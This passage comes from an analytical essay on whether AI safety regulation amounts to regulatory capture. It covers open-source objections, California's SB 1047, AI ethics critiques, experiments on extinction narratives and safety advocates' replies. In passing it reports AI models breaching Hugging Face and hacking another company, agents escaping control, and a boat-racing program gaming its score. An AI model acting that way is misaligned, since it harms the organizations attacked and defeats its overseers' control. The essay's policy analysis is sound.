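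LeCun exaggerated the proposals. The white paper suggested that it might be prudent not to open-source the dangerous capabilities of frontier models until someone could show that release was safe. This fell far short of a ban on open research, and Altman had told the Senate that the law should not stop open-source work. But some supporters of regulation accepted that their rules would stop open release at the frontier. Haggstrom (2023) quotes one who wanted developers to register very large training runs and eventually halt some of them. That supporter expected this to be "a de facto ban on sufficiently capable open source" frontier models. LeCun's warning was therefore less exaggerated for an open developer who hoped to catch up with OpenAI than for a hobbyist.

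LeCun had an interest in the matter, because Meta published its Llama models and stood to lose from such a rule. The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* reports that he repeated the argument as he was preparing to leave Meta, after Anthropic described a cyberattack that AI had carried out with little human oversight. *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026) transcribes a speech in which LeCun made a similar case at a United Nations event. This is some evidence that he was not just defending his employer.

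Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, went further than LeCun in an interview with the Australian Financial Review the same week, accusing companies of creating a fear of AI rather than only exploiting it. According to LinuxInsider's *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI*, he said that some large companies would rather not compete with open source, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". He named no company in the published quotations, and his accusation is hard to apply to Bengio, a university professor with no frontier model to sell. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported him saying that the idea of AI ending civilization and the idea of burdensome licences combined into a "massively, colossally dumb idea". Ng did say that he favoured "thoughtful regulation".

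Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, gathered a broader group at the end of October. Its *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* rejected the idea that only "tight and proprietary control" of foundational models can protect society. The statement acknowledged that criminals can abuse open models, but said the same was true of closed ones and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. It also warned that rushing into the wrong regulation could concentrate power, but did not mention licences or accuse any company. More than 1,800 people eventually signed, including LeCun, Ng and Narayanan, as well as Joy Buolamwini and Deborah Raji, who study the harms that AI systems already cause. They could agree on the statement because it left open how developers should release open models, a question on which the signers acknowledged they differed.

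### California's SB 1047 as a test case

A year later, open developers had an actual bill to argue about, California's Senate Bill 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024 and both houses passed that August. The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to a "covered model", one whose training cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, the usual measure of training compute. A state agency could change the compute threshold from 2027, but the $100 million would rise only with inflation. In his *Guide to SB 1047*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported the bill, treated these cost limits as the most important thing for readers to know.

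Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that Falcon cost less than a hundredth of that amount, so a small open-source group would have had no duties under the bill. But such groups rarely train a large model from scratch. They adapt one that a rich company such as Meta has published. If the bill had led Meta to stop publishing its best models, these groups would have lost their starting point without coming near the threshold themselves.

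Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol that included tests. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count. This exclusion helped open developers by limiting their responsibility to what the model added.

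The shutdown duty worried open developers because nobody can switch off a model on other people's computers. Under the first draft, a developer had to keep the ability to shut down a covered model until it had determined that the model lacked hazardous capabilities. A developer that could not determine this could not publish the model. By June, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), the duty applied only to models that developers controlled, and open-source developers could "rest easy". The definition in the same document was less clear, because it applied the words "controlled by a developer" to copies and modified versions but not to the covered model itself. The final text applied them to both, so a company that published its weights would have needed the ability to shut down only the copies it still ran.

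The rules on modified models were harder to settle. People adapt published models mainly by fine-tuning them, which means training them further on new data, and this can also remove their safeguards. Under the final text, anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model, using at least 3 × 10^25 operations (30% of the original threshold), became the developer of a new covered model and took on the duties. Legislators added the $10 million condition after June. Below those limits, the original developer still had to consider the risks from modified versions, or "derivatives". The final definition of a derivative left out copies fine-tuned for $10 million or less, in what looks like a drafting slip, but the developer's tests still had to assess the risks of later modification.

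The weight of this burden depended on how much certainty the law required. The first draft required a developer to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, even after others had modified the model. That is close to the guarantee Howard had called impossible. The California Legislature changed the phrase to "reasonable assurance", and the final text required "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence law. Under that standard, a court considers how carefully a developer acted, not whether it prevented every harm.

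The bill's supporters said in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* that a developer could still open-source a covered model if it ran safety tests and made a reasonable determination about the result. That was probably true for most models. But if the tests showed that a model could help someone build a biological weapon once its safeguards were gone, a closed company could still sell access with the safeguards in place, while an open developer would know that someone was likely to remove them and could hardly claim to have taken reasonable care. The bill would have banned the open release of such a model but only made it more burdensome to offer as a closed service.

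The committee denied that the bill created a licensing regime, and no official had to approve a model. But the June version included a requirement similar to a license: from 2028, developers would have needed a certificate from a private accredited auditor before releasing a covered model. The final text instead required a yearly audit, with a report that the Attorney General could ask to see. This change moved the bill from requiring permission towards monitoring, though the bill still prohibited unreasonably dangerous releases.

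Open developers also feared what officials might later do with the bill. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #179 Part 2*, recalls opponents asking how a government determined to "kill open source" could use the bill. The June version had offered the open-source community one of five seats on the supervising board, but one seat is little protection against a hostile majority. The fixed $100 million floor protected developers better, but it did not settle how strictly a court would read "reasonable care", so a company deciding whether to publish would have had to guess.

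Mozilla urged a veto on 29 August (*Mozilla encourages Gavin Newsom to veto popular AI regulation bill*), joining several of the largest AI companies. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill a month later. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous, and that it did not account for whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. The second objection resembles Howard's case for regulating use. The first would have worried open developers if anyone had acted on it, because many more of them would have been subject to a law that also covered smaller models.

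### Whether the risk of release justifies a limit

Safety advocates can defend a limit on open release without denying that it helps incumbents. According to Axios, Amodei argues that open-weight models become harder to control as they grow more capable, because nobody can revoke or update the weights after release. The developer of a closed model can fix it if it turns out to be dangerous, but a developer who publishes the weights has to catch the danger in testing before release. On this view, the risk justifies a limit regardless of who gains from it, so the limit would not be capture even if Anthropic benefited.

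Mowshowitz argues more bluntly that no law can both let anyone publish any model they like and deal with catastrophic risks. He cites the AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress introduced in July 2026 and which would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their models. The act would apply only to models that a company hosts, so it would leave out open-weight models, which cannot have a kill switch and are the hardest to stop. Open developers may fear that Congress will remove this exemption later.

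Open developers have several answers. Howard thought that thieves would eventually obtain closed weights. That is a real possibility, but publishing the weights gives them to everyone at once. He also argued that wide access lets far more people find and counter threats, as it has in computer security. This works best where defenders can act quickly on what they learn. A programmer can fix a software flaw and distribute the correction within days, but Howard admitted that if criminals could make a pathogen on benchtop DNA printers, securing all of those machines would be "a big job".

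Economists have added a more cautious argument. In Mozilla's *Statement from Economists on the Importance of Open Source AI*, 30 economists and other experts, including Claudia Goldin and David Autor, said that open models make it easier for new firms to enter the market. They compared the fear of open AI with early fears about encryption, a technology they believe has done far more good than harm. But they reported only "vigorous debate" about whether wider access helps malicious users. Their expertise supports the claim that restrictions would reduce competition, which many safety advocates already accept.

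The breach of Hugging Face is evidence for both sides. The models belonged to a closed developer that had failed to contain them, so keeping weights private does not make a model safe. But according to Mowshowitz, Altman later told reporters that OpenAI had permanently deactivated the model responsible. Nobody could have done that if the weights had been public.

### The open-weights letter of July 2026

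On 24 July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft and 23 other organizations published an open letter in favour of open weights. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, the letter came four days after reports that the Trump administration was again considering a ban on Chinese models, some of the most capable of which are open. The letter did not mention China. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, read it as an attempt to prevent any government move to restrict open weights in the name of safety.

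Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) repeated much of the 2023 case. It said that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', that a few closed models would be single points of failure, and that businesses should not have to depend on one supplier. It also asked the government not to confuse distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs, with theft. Distillation is one of the cheaper ways for a newcomer to catch up, so a sweeping restriction on it would create an entry barrier even without a licensing requirement.

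They conceded more than many open developers had in 2023. They wrote that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since a developer loses control of a model on release and what people then do to it is hard to trace or reverse. Nvidia told Axios that the risks of misuse "are not unique to open systems". Both statements can be true, because criminals can misuse either kind of model but a developer can withdraw only a closed one.

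The signers have commercial interests too. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and Microsoft rents out computers to run them on. Tom's Hardware observed that none of the original signers sold access to a closed frontier model, but some later signers do. Willison counted 235 signers by 2 August, including OpenAI, and Google and Amazon also joined. Anthropic is not on the list.

Those later signatures are hard to reconcile with the 2023 charge. Ng had said that large companies wanted to escape competition from open source, and LeCun had named the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Three years later both companies publicly opposed premature limits on open models. Signing a letter commits a company to little, though, and a company can praise open weights in general while supporting rules that would keep them from the frontier. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), published eight days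 before the letter, said the certification proposals the leading laboratories were then making would leave start-ups and open-source developers with "a much steeper climb". Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes Altman as trying to keep the advantages of openness while building an emergency brake for the frontier.

A brake of that kind could work only before anyone published the weights. The letter's signers wrote that prohibiting open weights was the wrong response to the risk. They also opposed "premature restrictions" and wanted protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". A brake might meet that standard if a dangerous result in testing counts as a demonstration. But if the harm has to happen first, the brake would come too late to stop the release of the model that caused it.

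## AI ethics scholars: extinction warnings as a way to set the agenda

Scholars of AI ethics, who study the harms that AI systems already cause, mostly fear that talk of catastrophe will produce too little AI law, or law aimed at the wrong target, whereas investors and open-source developers fear it will produce too much. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) gives examples of the harms that worry these scholars: policing that falls hardest on people of colour, hiring systems that mark down résumés that read as feminine, and the traumatic work that contractors in Kenya did for OpenAI at low pay. In these scholars' view, warnings of extinction suit the companies, because a legislator busy with a future superintelligence is not asking who should be held responsible for the products already on sale. This is a charge of agenda capture, often accompanied by a charge of capture by weak rules.

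### The reply to the pause letter

On 28 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published the letter calling for a six-month pause that Hawley later brought up in the Senate. More than 2,000 people signed it within days. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. On 31 March, the four rejected the letter in a statement from DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru founded.

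They agreed with some of its recommendations, such as watermarks to distinguish real from synthetic media, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They said the letter focused readers on imaginary "powerful digital minds" while companies were exploiting workers and taking other people's data, synthetic media was spreading, and power was concentrating in a few hands. They blamed longtermism, a philosophy that gives great weight to the distant future, and called it a dangerous ideology.

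Their argument about responsibility bears most directly on capture. They wrote that describing a program as a mind "misattributes agency", when accountability belongs to the builders. If a newspaper reports that an AI "decided" to reject a tenant, readers may forget that a landlord bought the software and a company sold it. But someone who predicts that a system will act against its makers' wishes can still hold the makers responsible. California's SB 1047, which grew out of such fears, put the duties on developers.

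The statement also exaggerated in saying that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms. Watermarks are a remedy for synthetic media, one of the harms the statement listed. And the letter is an odd example of an industry agenda, since it asked the leading companies to stop what they were doing. Mitchell's suspicion was narrower: according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, she said the letter promoted a narrative "that benefits the supporters of FLI", the Future of Life Institute. Elon Musk's foundation was a major donor to the institute, and Musk, who had signed the letter, announced a competitor to OpenAI that July. This is some evidence about Musk's motives, but very little about those of the other signers.

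The four scholars wanted regulation that would make companies document and disclose their training data and model architectures, and hold them accountable for what their products produce. The people most affected, such as gig workers and artists, would have a say in the rules. Because disclosure is a form of monitoring, these critics of extinction warnings were asking for one of the measures Blumenthal would propose at the Senate hearing.

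### Corporate power and licences without liability

In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton resigned from Google to warn that AI might surpass people and destroy them. Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, which runs an encrypted messaging service, had earlier organized Google's employees against a contract to build machine vision for military drones. She says the company forced her out in 2019, though Google says she chose to leave. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, she complained that Hinton had shown no solidarity when she, Gebru and Mitchell took risks to challenge Google. She said his warnings distract people from the fact that a handful of corporations decide what AI does and whom it serves.

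Hinton could be right about the danger whether or not he stood by his colleagues. On the danger itself, Whittaker said she saw no evidence that large models have "the spark of consciousness", and that people could still unplug the servers. But a system can do damage without being conscious, as the breach of Hugging Face showed, and somebody has to notice the damage before unplugging anything. *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, an Associated Press story carried by the Los Angeles Times in September 2026, attributes such incidents partly to companies that failed to police themselves or to design safe experiments, which supports Whittaker's point about control.

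Whittaker told Context in June 2023 that privacy law and labour organizing offered the best chance of curbing the companies' power. Large models depend on data that companies gather by watching people, so a privacy law would restrict something the companies need, whatever one believes about superintelligence.

The AI Now Institute, a research group that Whittaker co-founded, makes the fullest version of this argument in *AI's False Gods* (2025). It claims that the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed the industry along, because describing AI as all-powerful makes it look worth investing in. In its view, they also encourage the idea of an arms race with China, which the US government uses to justify helping American companies. And they reduce the policy debate to a choice between speeding up and slowing down, which leaves little room for other concerns,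 such as those of nurses who want a say in how hospitals use AI.

AI Now's scepticism about the technology is harder to share now than when it published the chapter. The chapter cites a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, 76% of whom thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current methods would produce artificial general intelligence. But general intelligence is a much higher bar than the one that matters for safety. A flawed system can still be dangerous, sometimes because of its flaws, and the models that breached Hugging Face were presumably well short of general intelligence.

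Sarah Myers West, the AI Now Institute's managing director and a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission, applied the argument to Altman's licensing proposal. In the institute's *The Senate’s hearing on AI regulation was dangerously friendly*, she predicted "some sort of superficial checkbox exercise", after which companies would say they were licensed and carry on without facing "any real liability when these systems go wrong". She also said that industry figures "position accountability right out into the future" by talking about artificial general intelligence (AGI). Altman had told Hirono that he wanted licences only for systems on the way to AGI, so GPT-4 would not have needed one.

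Whether a licence shields its holder from lawsuits depends on how legislators write the law. A driving licence does not excuse a driver from paying for a crash. But federal approval of a high-risk medical device blocks many lawsuits over its design, as the US Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* in 2008. West's objection therefore supports writing liability into a licensing law as much as it supports rejecting licensing.

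Mitchell told The Verge that she could imagine a "commercial ML developer license" for anyone who trains a model above some threshold, but added that the standards would have to be hard for companies to bend. As an example of such bending, she cited Clearview AI, which sold facial recognition to police forces as "100 percent" accurate, a figure that experts say came from skewed tests.

West also criticized audits, worrying that they would achieve too little. In the AI Now Institute's *Big Tech moves fast. DC doesn’t*, she said that they leave under-resourced third parties to police multibillion-dollar companies. In the AI Now Institute's *Congress is racing to regulate AI*, she criticized executives who describe AI as too difficult for Congress to grasp, because this moves accountability from elected officials to the industry.

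### Safety techniques as a defence against law

In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) extend the charge from what companies say to what they build. They start from the legal scholar Tim Wu's 2003 observation that the designers of file-sharing networks used code to reduce the burden of copyright law. Designers can use code to avoid existing law by putting an activity beyond its reach. Companies can also try to change the law, which Wu thought they did mainly by lobbying. Yew and Judge argue that companies can use technical work to try to change the law too.

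Their examples of avoidance concern privacy more than safety. In 2018 Google and Mastercard used encryption to match the advertisements people saw with what they later bought in shops, without either company seeing the other's raw records. Companies can argue that encrypted records are not personal data, so privacy law does not apply. In federated learning, users' devices do part of the training and send back only the results. Google told the European Union in 2021 that such techniques would make it hard to give regulators the access to its datasets that the draft AI Act required. The final Act did not explicitly exempt such techniques.

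The part about AI safety deals with attempts to change the law, and its best example is model evaluation, which means testing models for dangerous abilities. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to add specific safeguards if a model reaches a set level of capability. They present the tests as rigorous enough to trigger those promises, but they also tell lawmakers that the science of testing is young. In a 2024 letter on SB 1047, Amodei wrote that this was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Companies and governments then pay for research to improve the tests, which makes the voluntary promises more credible, while binding rules are delayed until the science matures.

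The two claims are compatible, because a test may be good enough for a company that can revise its policy next month but too crude to write into a statute. But a company that holds both views should not object to a law that requires testing without specifying the method. Anthropic's later support for California's Senate Bill 53, which requires disclosure and leaves the methods to developers, is at least consistent with this. OpenAI's lukewarm response, "live with it", fits Yew and Judge's account better.

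Yew and Judge make a similar argument about alignment, the effort to make models behave as people intend. In one method, Constitutional AI, a model replaces human raters in judging answers against written principles. Documents from the European Parliament described the method as if it ensured that an AI follows the rules. Yew and Judge fear that officials will accept such techniques as a substitute for human oversight, and that automating much of the safety work will make it harder to say who is liable for a failure. This is plausible, but the documents only described the method carelessly and did not create a legal exemption.

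AI ethics scholars have firmer evidence about open release. Google asked for open-source software to be outside the AI Act, and the final Act exempts it, except for high-risk and prohibited uses and some uses that carry transparency duties. Yet the open-source developers who opposed licensing would call this exemption a protection against capture, because it spares small projects a burden that Google could easily bear.

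Yew and Judge say that these techniques may still protect people. They examine what else the techniques can do for a company, but they do not measure whether any law ended up weaker as a result, which a finding of capture would require. Their argument applies to companies that offer safety work in place of law, and it does not count against advocates who want binding tests.

Some safety advocates have the same complaint. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety and now leads an advocacy organization, fears the catastrophes that AI Now considers a distraction. But he said in the Los Angeles Times story that the companies' talk of danger was a way to "dissipate and redirect" the political will to act.

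### Testing the claim of diversion

The same story repeated the charge of diversion in September 2026, when the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were again warning that their systems could endanger humanity. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that people were "once again" talking about existential risk while giving less priority to dangers that exist today. She pointed to military AI, which is "already used to kill people". The story also lists uncontrolled hacking among the subjects the companies would rather avoid, which is odd because safety advocates had been warning about agents that escape and hack other organizations. By 2026, present and future harms had become harder to tell apart than they were when "Stochastic Parrots" appeared.

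Extinction warnings might divert public concern, news coverage, or the time and money of legislators and funders. Evidence about one of these is weak evidence about the others.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how extinction warnings affect the public in three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, five about immediate harms such as bias, five about benefits, or, in a control group, none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later studies, how likely these were within ten years and how much they would matter.

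The alarming headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capacity to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Ratings for immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first study and by a statistically insignificant 0.12 in the third. Even after reading about extinction, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

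One exception came in the second study, where the alarming headlines lowered participants' rating of how much immediate harms would matter by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, so they corrected for the chance that some results would look significant by luck. After the correction, this result was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051, against the usual threshold of 0.05). The third study, with 4,800 participants, found a rise of 0.11, which could easily be due to chance. Their figures imply a margin of error from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4, so a drop as large as the second study's is unlikely.

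The experiments are good evidence that a few headlines do not make people stop caring about bias or job losses, but they provide less evidence about the effect of years of coverage. Ratings also favor the companies, because a person can worry more about everything at once, whereas a Senate committee has limited time. The first two studies also included rankings, which are closer to a real choice, but Hoes and Gilardi base their conclusion on the ratings. They also cite research on British headlines by Roe and Perkins and say that alarmist coverage often follows existential themes. That research is evidence of what newspapers printed, but it does not show what they would have printed instead.

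West and AI Now were talking mainly about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, concludes that the experiments are evidence against the idea that extinction warnings simply distract individuals, but don't settle how the warnings affect funding and regulatory attention. It also reports the view of Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas leave a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

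To show that gap, researchers could sort hearings, bills, grants and enforcement staff by the harm they address, and compare the period before spring 2023 with the years after. A smaller share for present harms would not be enough evidence, because the total might have grown as AI attracted more attention. Work on present harms would have to shrink, or grow more slowly than in places where extinction warnings had less influence. Researchers would also have to rule out other causes. President Trump has dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "hoax", according to the Los Angeles Times, so if his administration neglects algorithmic bias, a preoccupation with extinction can hardly be the reason.

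The Senate hearing of May 2023 is a small test of whether extinction warnings crowd out present harms, and the result is mixed. Blumenthal opened it with a statement generated by ChatGPT. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, ChatGPT's explanation for the themes was his record on data privacy and algorithmic discrimination. The discussion was mostly about near-term effects such as job loss, bias and election interference, according to Diziet's (2023) *Brief notes on the Senate hearing on AI oversight*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many readers worry about catastrophic AI. Yet The Verge noted that nobody mentioned AI-driven surveillance and that facial recognition came up once, in passing. Present harms as a whole were not crowded out, but some that ethics scholars had studied for years hardly featured, and the senators might have overlooked those even without any talk of superintelligence.

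Some legislators have repeated the warning about distraction. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* describes a report in which Britain's House of Lords said that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not divert policymakers from more immediate problems. The Lords still thought that catastrophic risks could not be ruled out, and apparently believed policymakers could attend to both.

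### One law for both kinds of harm

The European Union's AI Act shows that a legislature can restrict present-day uses of AI and also regulate the most capable general-purpose models. The 2023 draft prohibited predictive policing and mass surveillance, and The Verge reported that digital rights experts had praised it. West said of those bans, "That's where the conversation needs to be headed". The final Act kept narrower versions of them. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the Act also requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay.

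The same reporting duty can cover both catastrophic risks and present harms, so lawmakers need not choose between them. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes deaths and disruption to critical infrastructure, but also breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so a company might have to report a discriminatory failure as well as a dangerous one. This is only one law, however, and it does not apply to AI built solely for military use, so it leaves out the harm that Shoker named.

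### Agreement on who gains, disagreement on what to do

The ethics scholars agree with the investors that the leading companies may profit from the rules now under discussion. When The Verge collected reactions to Altman's testimony, it quoted West alongside Emad Mostaque, then head of the model developer Stability AI, who said that regulation "invariably favours incumbents". Clem Delangue of Hugging Face thought a licence to train models would "further concentrate power in the hands of a few", a concern the Stochastic Parrots authors had raised in much the same words.

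The ethics scholars disagree with Andreessen and Gurley about where the companies' power comes from. Andreessen and Gurley fear a law that shuts out competitors, so they oppose passing one. The ethics scholars think the companies already have too much power, through their control of data and computing, and would keep it if governments did nothing. Some would go much further than disclosure and liability. *AI Policy for Whom?* (Ericson, Carli and colleagues, 2025) argues that even the EU's AI Act is too friendly to markets and proposes an "explicitly anti-capitalist" policy, with democratic control over the infrastructure of AI.

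The investors could make the same argument against several of these remedies. A start-up may not survive a lawsuit that would barely affect Google, and a strict privacy law might protect companies that collected their data before it passed. "Stochastic Parrots" proposed no threshold to spare small developers, but the disclosure it asked for would probably help newcomers. OpenAI stopped publishing details of its models partly for competitive reasons, as Sutskever admitted, and a law that made it publish its training data and architecture would give its rivals information it had withheld.

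## How safety advocates answer the charge

Safety advocates reply that the fear of advanced AI is older than the AI companies and may be justified regardless of who profits from it. They add that many people who share this fear want to stop the companies' main work, and that a greedy company would deny the danger instead of announcing it. Some also say that "regulatory capture" has become a phrase lobbyists use to defeat rules. Most of these replies are about motive. A smaller group of advocates accepts that companies could capture safety rules and has suggested ways to prevent it.

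### A worry older than the companies

The idea that people could lose control of machines is decades older than DeepMind (founded in 2010), OpenAI (2015) and Anthropic (2021). Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that a machine might carry out the purpose we gave it before we noticed that the purpose was wrong. I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person would be the last invention we needed to make, provided it let us keep it under control.

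Advocates cite Hinton and Bengio more often than any other living scientists. *Can Humanity Survive AI* calls them the two most prominent AI researchers to join those who worry about extinction. They were listed first on an October 2023 position paper that warned of "an irreversible loss of human control". Both have gained public attention, but neither had a frontier model to protect after Hinton left Google, so they are good counterexamples to Andreessen's claim that the experts are paid to worry.

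Yann LeCun answered that such people are rare. In an October 2023 post accusing three executives of attempting regulatory capture, copied in the forum thread *Regulate Us!*, he wrote that very few academics believed in the "doomsday scenarios". He called Hinton, Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark "singular-but-vocal exceptions". He gave no figures, and a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that the research group AI Impacts ran that month suggests he was wrong. Most respondents did not expect AI to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, but their median estimate of the chance was 5%.

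Executives are harder to defend than professors. *Reverse regulatory capture*, an essay on LessWrong, proposes comparing what people said before and after they had a profit motive. Altman does fairly well on this test. In early 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival and that governments should regulate its development. But he also hoped that regulation would slow down the bad developers and speed up the good ones, and he presumably counted his own laboratory among the good, so his support for regulation could have been both sincere and commercially useful.

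That is why the more careful critics are not troubled by how long people have worried about AI. The R Street Institute compares safety advocates to the Baptists in Bruce Yandle's "bootleggers and Baptists" theory, who objected to alcohol long before any bootlegger profited from their objection.

### Interest and truth

When critics answer a warning about AI by pointing out that Anthropic might profit from it, safety advocates accuse them of the genetic fallacy, which is judging a claim true or false only by where it came from. For example, a man who sells fire alarms gains if you believe him that the wiring in your house is dangerous, but that does not make the wiring safe, and an electrician can check it.

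The salesman's interest does matter if no electrician is available and you have only his word. The value of his warning then depends on how often he would give it in a house with sound wiring. Suppose one house in five has dangerous wiring. An independent inspector warns the owners of 90% of the dangerous houses and, by mistake, 10% of the sound ones. If he warns you, the chance that your wiring is dangerous rises from 20% to 69%. The salesman warns the owners of all the dangerous houses but also 80% of the sound ones, so his warning raises the chance only to 24%. His interest makes his warning nearly worthless, but it does not make the warning evidence that the house is safe, which is how some critics treat the companies' warnings. By the same reasoning, an admission against the speaker's interest deserves extra weight, as when a developer reports that its own models broke into another company.

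Much of the case for AI risk consists of arguments and experiments that outsiders can check. Anyone can examine the program that Clark described, which set its boat on fire to score points, and decide whether it supports his fear. But much of what the newest models do in internal tests is visible only to the companies, and most legislators could not judge the results even if they saw them. The senators who heard Altman in May 2023 had to rely largely on testimony, so it was fair to ask what he stood to gain.

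This reply also defends only the warning, while the capture charge is about the rule. Dangerous wiring would justify a law requiring alarms, but not a law that lets only one company sell them.

### Advocates who want the companies stopped

PauseAI, a protest group founded in 2023, wants governments to agree to stop training the most powerful models until developers can show that doing so is safe. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, wants an international halt to work on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Two of its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, made the case for a halt in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Neither policy seems likely to benefit OpenAI, whose investors have paid for growth that depends on better models.

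Tegmark, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, organized the 2023 letter that called for a six-month pause. The Guardian (2023) reported that more than 30,000 people had signed it by September. Tegmark said he had not expected the letter to stop the companies, and blamed a "race to the bottom" for their failure to halt. His explanation implies that some executives might stop if everyone had to. A critic could reply that a company in such a race would benefit from a rule that stopped its rivals.

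Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported SB 1047, is one of Anthropic's more detailed critics among safety advocates. In 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay on slowing the most advanced AI work, followed by a second part with principles for legislation. In a commentary on the second part, Mowshowitz attacked Anthropic's "race to the top" strategy, in which the company adopts responsible practices and market pressure leads others to copy them. He objected that Anthropic also races to build superintelligence and so pushes its rivals to go faster, while its standard of responsibility is "still woefully inadequate". Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. Mowshowitz wanted him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party, and suspected that he would not.

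Mowshowitz agreed with several of Amodei's proposals but doubted they would constrain AI companies in practice. He could not see how to specify a risk report that xAI, Meta or even Anthropic would find difficult to game. As evidence, he cited Anthropic's decision to write one framework to comply with California's Senate Bill 53 and keep a separate safety policy "for real". Anthropic and OpenAI had also promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. According to Mowshowitz, they gave evaluators less access than promised because they had intellectual property to hide.

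This is close to a charge of capture by weak rules, and it comes from someone who thinks AI may kill everyone. It shows that safety advocates are not simply the companies' allies, but it is little help in predicting what legislators will do with the advocates' demands. If PauseAI asks for a halt and a company asks for an audit, Congress may pass the audit as a compromise. The advocates who wanted a halt would then have helped the company get the rule it preferred. This is speculation, and a critic could say it of any movement with a radical wing, but in Yandle's model the Baptists need not get the law they wanted.

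### Warning as a business strategy

Industries usually respond to evidence that their products are dangerous by disputing it, as tobacco companies did for decades. Where a regulator already exists, they may also try to persuade it to overlook the danger. *Regulatory Capture* (2026) describes the Minerals Management Service, the US agency that oversaw offshore drilling when the Deepwater Horizon platform exploded in 2010 and killed eleven workers. Federal investigators found that its staff had accepted meals, gifts and sometimes illegal payments from the companies they regulated, and had rubber-stamped inspection reports. The oil companies did not secure this leniency by publicly warning that drilling could be catastrophic.

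Safety advocates ask why a company that cared only about profit would tell the Senate that its technology could cause a catastrophe, when it might avoid regulation altogether by saying the opposite. They can point to Meta, which took that more familiar course. Gizmodo's *Meta's AI guy* mocked Meta's LeCun for trying to dissuade regulators by telling them that AI was not all that impressive.

The comparison with tobacco is weaker than it looks, because warning people about cigarettes doesn't increase sales. The AI Now Institute has argued that warning that a machine might outwit humanity makes it sound worth investing in. Speakers also risk little by warning of a future danger when they haven't backed a particular law. A company can call for regulation in general and then fight the bills that would cost it money. The Star's *AI’s future could be ‘open-source’ or closed* (2023) reported that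 technology leaders were doing something like this, calling for rules while "lobbying hard to make sure the new rules work in their favour".

The advocates are right that simple greed would not obviously produce these warnings, but a mixture of sincerity, salesmanship and lobbying could. Support for a specific and expensive rule would be better evidence of sincerity than any speech. In his second essay, Amodei opposed federal legislation that would broadly stop states from setting stricter rules, and said that compliance with an AI law should not protect a company from being sued. Both positions could cost Anthropic a great deal. The second also addresses Sarah Myers West's fear that companies would use licences to avoid being sued. Anthropic's conduct when Congress drafts a bill will be stronger evidence than the essay.

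### The charge as a shield against rules

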